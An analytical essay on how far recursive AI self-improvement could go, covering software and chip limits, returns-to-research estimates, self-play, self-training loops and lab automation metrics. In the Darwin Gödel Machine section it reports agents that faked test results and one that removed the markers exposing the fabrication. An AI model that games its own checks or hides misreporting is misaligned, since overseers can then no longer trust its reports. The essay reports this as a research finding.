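In 2026 the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead of AI on such questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professionals beat the bots in a tournament that ran from January to April. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolates that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July, against 36 for top professionals, and draw level about six months later. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the median "superforecaster" was still first in another ranking, ForecastBench, but that several AI systems were too close behind for the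 difference to be statistically significant. This report deserves some caution because Lightning Rod makes forecasting models itself, and the human scores date from 2024 and a different set of questions.

Some papers already claim that AI has caught up with people at forecasting, because it does as well as they do on questions about past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can leak into such tests, and recommends live tournaments instead.

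Even a perfect forecaster can't get a perfect score. On the *Brier score*, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 30% chance, the best possible forecast is 30%, and its average penalty is 0.21. A forecast of 40% has an average penalty of 0.22. That difference is so small that it would take over 300 questions like this to clearly distinguish the better forecaster's lead from luck. The Metaculus Cup, where top humans and AI systems compete each season, has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten.

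If AI matches the best people, we won't know whether they were near the ceiling until we see whether it goes on to surpass them by a wide margin.

### AI research

AI research mixes all four kinds of task. A benchmark has a maximum score. Predicting which line of research will succeed in five years is very hard. A large training run takes months, and the search for better algorithms is open-ended, as far as anyone knows. As with Thorstad's bottlenecks, the slowest kind of task limits how fast research can progress, however fast the thinking gets.

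Intelligence can still change how much researchers learn from each run. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive at AI research as people. The figure would be closer to three if every breakthrough has to wait for a long series of small results, and closer to a thousand if people regularly miss breakthroughs that they could have found in the data they already have. Nobody has measured which is true. Either way, a laboratory that can afford only four full-size training runs a year will get four results, no matter how intelligent the system planning them is, unless the system finds a way to make the runs cheaper.

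## How much room is left in software and hardware?

If a laboratory launched a system able to do AI research without people and then never got another chip, every further gain would have to come from better software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) guess that software efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with 11 as the middle estimate. They put recent AI progress, from software and computing together, at about a factor of ten a year, so each order of magnitude equals about a year of recent progress.

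They first compare AI with the human brain, which learns from far less computation, and then guess how much better than the brain a learner could be. For the second step, Davidson interviewed people about possible improvements and how large they might be, and had others review the answers. He calls the resulting limits "especially speculative". When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, he agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. (It should also make a low ceiling more likely.)

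### What a human lifetime can tell us

If the brain does between 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second, a person uses 10^23 to 10^24 operations by age thirty. GPT-4's training took 20 to 200 times as many. If starting an intelligence explosion requires a training run of 10^27 operations, the first system able to start one would have to become 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient at learning to match a person.

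The comparison is useful because graduate students show that human-level skill can be learned with 10^24 operations. Forethought argues that the limit is unlikely to be just above the first capable systems, since those will probably need far more computation to learn than people do.

But the lifetime figure leaves out the enormous amount of searching evolution did to produce the brain a baby starts with. Developers might not have to repeat that search, but they would still have to find a good starting design. The brain's way of learning might also run badly on chips.

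The comparison is also about learning, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much compute each copy needs to run. A method that cut training compute a thousandfold without changing the compute needed to run each copy would not let the laboratory run more researchers. Since nobody thinks the brain is the best possible learner, the comparison gives only a minimum for the room left. Most of the 11 orders of magnitude come from the interviews.

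### Turning orders of magnitude into years

Eleven orders of magnitude are about 36.5 doublings. If software efficiency doubles every six months, Forethought's rough figure for the recent pace, they take 18 years. If AI researchers speed this up to a doubling every month, they take three:

| Doubling time | 6 orders of magnitude | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 15 years | 27 years | 40 years |
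| 6 months | 10 years | 18 years | 27 years |
| 1 month | 1.7 years | 3 years | 4.4 years |

The table unrealistically assumes a constant pace right up to the limit. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research yields less as software approaches the limit, so progress slows.

How much this matters depends on the *returns ratio*, written λ/β in Jones's growth theory. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Like the exponent r in the standard equation, it is above 1 when the loop accelerates and below 1 when the loop slows down.

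At the limit the ratio must be zero, because no amount of research achieves anything. Forethought points out that nobody knows how quickly it will fall on the way. So take the simplest case, where it falls in a straight line, by the same amount for each order of magnitude. Start with Davidson and Houlden's middle values, a ratio of 1.2 and a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, and let the first doubling take a month. (The calculation that follows is an illustration, not theirs, and it ignores duplicated effort.)

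The ratio drops below 1 once software is about 70 times better, and the loop stops accelerating at that point. Even so, software improves more than 10,000-fold in the first year. It gets halfway to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude, after a little over two years. A doubling takes seven months by then, and more than two thousand years at three quarters of the way.

The limit in this example is 11 orders of magnitude, but no laboratory would ever achieve more than about seven. An estimate of the theoretical limit can therefore be far above the level where progress stops in practice. Even so, a few orders of magnitude in the first year or two would be extraordinary. As Ord says of hyperbolic growth, a model may fit only briefly and still cover a very large range of capability.

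Davidson and Houlden ran their own model with many combinations of inputs. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the recent pace into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their estimates fall between the view that progress would soon stall and the view that AI would reach physical limits within days.

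It's harder to say what such gains would do for the ability of a single system. Under the 2020 scaling law, increasing effective compute by 11 orders of magnitude would cut a model's error at predicting text by less than three quarters. But even small reductions in this error can matter a lot. Forethought notes that GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, yet GPT-2 mostly babbled while GPT-3 could write working code.

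### Measuring the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio before launch from the progress of human research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual method, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the ratio is above 1, and a loop in which algorithms supply the researchers should accelerate.

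For algorithms in general, Forethought uses a median improvement of 28% a year. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees both grew by roughly 7% a year, so the ratio of the two rates is about 4. The method is crude, and Forethought urges especially strong caution about this result.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a newer estimate and collects several earlier ones. Together with Forethought's figures, they look like this:

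| What improved | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| AI systems at fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Computer vision | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solvers for lists of yes-or-no conditions | 3.5 | not given |
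| Algorithms in general | about 4 | not given |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Forethought adds that efficiency figures understate progress, because new systems can also do things that old ones couldn't do at all. Allowing for this, it puts the ratio for AI software between about 1 and 4.

Software improves at a similar pace at first whether the ratio is just above 1 or just below it. If the first doubling takes a month, software gets about a thousand times better in 8.2 months with a ratio of 1.07, and in 10.3 months with a ratio of 0.99. The first curve eventually reaches a vertical asymptote while the second keeps slowing down, but the difference would be hard to notice over that range. Even with a ratio of 0.7, Forethought calculates that software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. If the ceiling is only a few orders of magnitude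 up, the starting speed matters more than whether the ratio is above or below 1.

Tadepalli also criticizes the use of a single ratio, because the usual equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli instead splits AI research into many tasks that can't replace one another. *Capability* here means the share of tasks AI can do at all, and *efficiency* means the amount of work each chip does on those tasks.

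If the number of chips and human staff stays fixed, an intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less of it.

Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. If people do 10% of the work now, they do 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. The returns to capability are 3.45, well above the 1 needed for an explosion, but the returns to efficiency are only 1.07. In simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases.

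Tadepalli rightly warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The task lengths come from a suite of only 96 tasks, and the calculation assumes that research work has the same distribution of task lengths, even at lengths much greater than any in the suite. The model also has no ceiling, because it assumes each 1% of technical progress brings the same percentage gains forever. We can use it to judge whether the loop would accelerate at today's returns, but not where it would stop.

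*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from the rest of the economy. Better AI helps research in other fields, which in turn helps AI, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI takes over all of software research and 5% of research elsewhere, and growth reaches a vertical asymptote within six years. So a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself might still accelerate with this outside feedback. There is as much reason to doubt this asymptote as any other, since a real loop has delays.

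### How fast is software improving now?

The biggest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's result is the current rate of efficiency progress. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

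Tadepalli's preferred measure uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It tracks the computation needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better chips. By this measure, models became about 3.2 times as efficient each year. Because the measure covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the estimate to 2.5 times as efficient each year.

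Software plausibly becomes about 1.5 to 7.5 times as efficient each year. Over a decade, that compounds to about 67 times at the lower rate and nearly 600 million times at the higher one.

People disagree partly because they measure different things, such as the cost of training a model or the cost of running one. Falling prices can overstate software progress, because prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept lower profits. Most training estimates understate software progress, because they leave out better prompts, tools and fine-tuning.

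How fast training becomes more efficient also depends on the task. According to the OpenAI analyses that Forethought cites, the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved every 16 months. For the board game Go it halved every 4 months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days. The Go and Dota figures come from rougher analyses of short periods, when researchers had just started serious work on those games and had a lot of obvious waste to remove.

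Sources define "efficiency" differently. If a new model writes better code for the same money, Forethought counts this as a gain in capability, while Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency. Both definitions are reasonable, but it would be a mistake to use a growth rate from one in a model built on the other.

### When the experiments run out

All these measurements come from years when laboratories were buying more and more chips, which may explain the progress. More computing allows more experiments, and each increase in scale may also have made new easy improvements possible. A loop with a fixed stock of chips would have neither advantage. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate of the returns ratio from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of roughly 0.5 to 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the returns to research outside steady growth as something researchers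 still have to measure.

How bad the problem is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, it can't. The table shows how much the total research effort grows when a laboratory gets more AI labour but no more computing for experiments. (It gives labour and computing equal weight, purely for illustration.)

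| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.893 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 30 | about 325 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

In the first row, ten times the labour gets most of the possible benefit, and a million brilliant AI researchers would be little better than ten. In the last row, extra labour keeps adding benefit.

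Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They reasoned that if researchers become more expensive relative to computing, and computing can do the same job, a company will buy more computing for each researcher. The strength of this response gives σ.

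The first version compares research labour with the amount of computing used for research. It gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so computing and labour replace each other easily and a software explosion looks possible.

Their second version instead counts experiments near the frontier, which are test runs about as large as the training of a leading model. If leading models become ten times larger, the same chips can run only a tenth as many of these experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. On Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a loop with σ below 1 can explode only if ideas get *easier* to find as research progresses. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI's help, which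 Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The same history supports both answers. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per researcher, as if they were substituting computing for researchers. But leading models grew so fast that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't replace them.

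The data are too weak to choose between the two. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing went into research, so Whitfill and Wu took one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

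The first estimate isn't secure either. With data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, it falls to 0.893. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but by their own reasoning a value below 1 means that computing eventually becomes a bottleneck. Still, as the table shows, a σ of 0.893 would allow research to speed up a great deal before that happens.

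Forethought suggests several ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers could design better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts, or stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. They could work on prompts and scaffolds, which need little computing power. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

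The last suggestion helps less than it seems to. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. That is a large one-off gain, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed multiple like this doesn't change whether the loop explodes. To change that, AI would have to *keep getting better* at learning from small experiments.

Tadepalli's 49% figure omits this bottleneck because the model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing they need for experiments. Including the bottleneck could only make an explosion less likely.

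Still, a shortage of experiments slows progress without lowering the ceiling. If research can go only twice as fast as today, so that software doubles every three months, eleven orders of magnitude would take at least nine years, and probably much longer, as improvements get harder to find.

### Better predictions from the same data

Sebastian Benthall proposed a different kind of limit in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). To achieve its goals, an agent has to predict the results of its actions, which Benthall models as Bayesian reasoning. The agent starts with an estimate of how plausible each hypothesis is and revises it using data. Once it does this perfectly, it needs more data to improve its predictions, because rewriting its own code can't help. Benthall concluded that people worried about runaway self-improvement should worry about access to data and its storage instead.

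For some problems this limit is very close. Suppose a bent coin has landed heads 53 times in 100 tosses, and you want to know how often it will land heads in the long run. Without other information, the sensible estimate is about 53%, which will typically be off by around five percentage points. A superintelligence with the same 100 tosses could do no better than someone who counted the heads. Halving the error would take 400 tosses in total.

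But the bound only describes where improvement ends. It is an argument against superintelligence only if people are already near it, and there is little reason to think they are, except on simple problems like the coin. A perfect reasoner would weigh every hypothesis that fits the data, while a human scientist considers a handful, mostly learned from other people. The theorem doesn't establish whether the gap between the two is small or huge.

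### How much better can chips get?

The physical limits on chips are better understood. A computer must use at least about 0.02 electronvolts for each bit of information it erases, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can multiply about 10^15 pairs of 8-bit numbers a second and add up the results. That is about 4 million electronvolts per multiplication. DaemonicSigil's theoretical minimum was below 0.32 electronvolts, so energy efficiency could improve by about seven orders of magnitude.

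Chips made with today's type of transistor can't get close to that, because they have to charge and discharge wires and their transistors leak current even when idle. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho and two colleagues added up these losses and estimated that the best possible chip of this type would do about 200 times as much computing per unit of energy as the chips of the time. This is only 2.3 orders of magnitude, far less than Davidson and Houlden's guess for software, but the estimate rests on much firmer evidence.

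If each new generation of chips took two years and doubled efficiency, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years. AI might design the chips much faster, but Davidson and colleagues expect that replacing the existing stock would still take many months. A laboratory that couldn't wait could buy more chips and electricity. Most of the remaining five orders of magnitude would need a different type of hardware, and probably new factories to make it.

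## What have self-improving systems done so far?

To learn how far a real self-improving loop would get before it stalled, we need to look at loops that have run, because we can't work this out from estimates of the room left in software and chips. Of these loops, game programs that teach themselves resemble an intelligence explosion the least, because getting better at a game doesn't help anyone design a better program. But they have run for long enough to show where their growth flattened.

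### Board games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), began by playing random moves. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead, and so chose better moves than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from, and the cycle repeated.

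After 36 hours, a first version overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind then trained a version with twice as many layers for 40 days:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only, without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

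The larger version matched Master after 21 days. It gained only about 330 points in the remaining 19 days, so its growth had slowed greatly, at a level far above any person's.

AlphaGo Zero's improvement slowed before it reached perfect play, and the size of its network is a likely reason. With search, the program was more than 2,000 Elo points stronger than its network alone, so the network still had much to learn from the search results but seems to have had trouble learning it. Other evidence that self-play can stall short of perfect play comes from KataGo, a superhuman program that also learned this way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games. It used a trick that human amateurs can learn, and that led to positions KataGo had hardly ever met when playing itself.

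AlphaZero (2018) used the same method for chess. It overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after four hours, and DeepMind stopped training after nine. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Very strong chess programs draw most of their games against each other, which keeps the Elo lead small even when one is much better. AlphaZero hadn't reached the ceiling of chess either, since later versions of Stockfish are far stronger than the one it played.

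*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found a true ceiling. Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex on small boards, where their distance from perfect play can be measured. Ten times as much computing added about 500 Elo points until a program played perfectly, after which more computing added nothing. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven.

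None of these programs could change the way it learned; people made those changes. KataGo's developer, David Wu, found improvements that cut the computing needed for this kind of training about fiftyfold. A self-improvement loop would have to find improvements like those by itself.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

The rules of Go determine who has won, but when a language model trains on its own writing, there is often no comparable way to check whether the writing is right. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues got around this in *STaR* (2022) by using questions with known answers. They had a model write out its reasoning, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. A model with 6 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a model 30 times its size.

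Without known answers, the model has to grade its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines when this helps. It depends on the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much the average quality of a model's answers rises when the model filters out those it grades as wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When it checks its work, it accepts all 60 right answers and half of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 80 answers it accepts, 75% are right, so the gap in accuracy between its accepted answers and all its answers is 15 percentage points. If training on the accepted answers raises its score to 75%, its remaining mistakes are probably ones it would accept when checking. If it accepts all of them, the gap is zero and another round of training won't improve it.

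Song and colleagues found that models stopped gaining from checking their own work after two or three rounds of self-improvement. The models' answers also became less varied, which left fewer distinct answers to choose from. Larger models had more to gain from checking at the start, relative to their error rate.

Models in other experiments stopped improving just as early. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh and colleagues got most of the gain on programming problems from the first round, and further rounds made the model worse. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used one copy of a model to invent mathematics problems and another to solve them, and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The model got better at mathematics, but as the problems got harder, the share of the answers treated as correct that were actually correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the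 third.

The longest run of gains comes from Self-Rewriting, a 2026 system in which a model with 27 billion parameters edits its own weights. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the model improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen before. That is an average of less than one point per round, and smaller models either didn't benefit or got worse.

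Training against an outside check can continue for much longer, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but researchers disagree about what it adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. So the original model may set a ceiling, but that ceiling depends at least partly on how people set up the training.

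Training on model-written text can also make a model worse, an effect called *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained each generation of a small model on text from the one before. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Rare words and facts disappear first, because a sample of text often misses them, so the next model can't learn them.

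Collapse requires throwing away the old data. In a simple statistical model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that if each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n times the original. If the new data are added to the old, it is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... ≈ 1.64

times the original. After 100 generations, the first method has multiplied the error by 100 and the second by less than 1.64. Keeping the human data therefore prevents collapse, at least in this model. It doesn't make the hundredth generation any better than the first.

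### Programs that rewrite their own code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the loop in question. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it can rewrite its own code, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It works like this:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. Let it read the records of its own failures and propose a change to its own code.
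3. Make the change and test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, add it to the archive.

The first agent fixed 20% of the bugs in its test set from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. It ended at its 80-round limit, so we can't tell from it where the gains would have stopped.

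Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent that proposed the changes never improved, and that version did worse. This is some evidence that the improvements helped the system find further improvements. But fixing bugs and editing one's own code are unusually similar tasks, and the language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, so the loop could only improve how well the agent used it. Some agents also cheated. When Zhang and colleagues tried to stop an agent from making up the results of tests it hadn't run, one agent removed the markers that revealed the fabrication.

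Newer systems have gone further within the same limits. AIDE² ran for eight days without human involvement and found seven successive improvements to itself, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). It also got better at tasks it hadn't seen and cheated less often. But nobody has shown that the final version was better than the first at finding improvements. If it was no better, the loop would keep adding improvements at its original pace until they ran out. Another system, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6%, again without changing its underlying model.

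Most of the cost of self-improvement seems to come from checking changes. In RSI Tax, an analysis reported by 虎嗅网, verification accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the total. If a more intelligent system could propose changes at no cost but needed just as many checks, the total would fall by only 6% to 25%. Better proposals would reduce the checking too, because the system would test fewer bad ideas.

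*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically, and builds on the best versions. The system found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969. It also found a better way to assign jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power, and made one important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster.

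That last result shortened Gemini's training by 1%, so AI did speed up AI development in this case. But if each round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take about 69 rounds, and Novikov and colleagues wrote that a round took months. By comparison, if software efficiency doubles every six months, ordinary progress yields a 1% gain in less than three days.

### Inside the laboratories

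AI companies run the most complete self-improvement loop so far. Their researchers use each model to build the next, and everything from the data to the chips can change between models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about how much of this work AI does.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development. The index runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the work was at AL5.

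Anthropic compiled a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how each was done, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels (凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). A model may well rate work done by models like itself too high or too low. The index is a percentage, so it has to flatten eventually. It also doesn't measure speed, since a task that AI leads can still wait two days for its supervisor.

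OpenAI reported a similar stage in September 2026, when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), Naam, whose 2014 model gave such low ceilings, read OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat.

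#### Has progress sped up?

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up progress as well as doing more of the work. It combined the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests into one index. Since October 2025, this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). After considering all its evidence, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

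Outsiders can't check the figure of 80%, so it is hard to know how far to believe it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it might help competitors go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)), which may be true.

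The public part of the evidence can be read in other ways. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi, who agrees with METR, concedes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the newer, unreleased models rule this out. Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

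According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute wasn't the cause. But laboratories also use a lot of computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers, and if that use grew faster, it would explain some of the progress.

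Staff report productivity gains much larger than the speedup in model progress. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's figure that each contributor was merging eight times as much code as before to conclude that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree with him. If staff were 12 times as productive while progress was only 1.9 times as fast, Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic would imply that nearly half of what determines the pace hadn't sped up at all. The self-reports are probably too high, and they come from users of the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year. Still, the self-reports are hard to reconcile with METR's finding no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration within the next year.

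Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from private figures. The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that, according to a later filing, Anthropic has met it.

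So this loop hasn't levelled off, but it hasn't clearly shown runaway growth either. If AI makes progress twice as fast and then stays at that pace, the index rises along a steeper straight line. Cotra points out that if the acceleration itself compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from one bend in the line which of these will happen, let alone how high the line could go.

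### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are already improving themselves, but expects friction to weaken the process considerably. He sets three conditions for an intelligence explosion: models must be able to keep building better models, each generation must bring larger gains than the last, and friction must not cancel out the gains. He thinks friction will prevent each from being met, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

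One thing that slows self-improvement is that AI is best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. Training a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging the others, and Lambert estimates that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. Another obstacle is that agents running on the same model tend to have the same ideas. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but very few could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

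The first point has the best evidence so far. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks that about 60 researchers contributed from the development of language models, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. An agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours on a leading chip (or the equivalent) to improve it. Its score is the share of the gap between the starting solution and a theoretically perfect result that it closes. For example, an agent that raises the share of problems solved from 11% to 74% has closed 71% of the gap.

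The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. On pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents often gave up early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. This fits Lambert's view that AI is much better at refining some parts of the process than at improving the whole.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived, though it has in Ord's broad sense. We can't tell from the benchmark how far away the fully automatic kind is. A perfect score may be impossible on many tasks, and without scores for human researchers, we don't know whether 29.7% is poor or excellent. Twelve chip-hours is also tiny compared with a real training experiment. GPT-6 Astra, released only about a month earlier, had scored 24.9%.

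Lambert's second point is weaker than it looks when applied to a loop without people. He is surely right that a person can't think of 300 tasks a day, but AI might take over that job too. He expects models to run into the same problem because they'll all search in the same places. That is plausible for copies of one model (λ measures this duplicated effort), but the next model could still have better ideas. His argument supports slower growth more than a ceiling. He doesn't claim that progress will stop soon, and he thinks the loop could still produce AI able to replace most remote workers.

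### What people still supply

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and the answer differs for each of these systems. In AlphaGo Zero it was the weights of one network, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine it was the software around a language model. In Anthropic's case it is a whole company, including its staff. The company can change nearly everything about itself but depends on people throughout. The systems that ran without people could change only a small part of themselves.

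People also decided what counted as better by choosing the tasks (Go, the bug reports and the test questions) and writing the programs that scored the results. Scoring was easy for Go, but AI research has no comparable score, because the real test of a new idea is whether it helps produce better AI several generations later. A loop without people would have to judge that itself, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's forged test results show how such judgments can go wrong when the system being judged can interfere with them.

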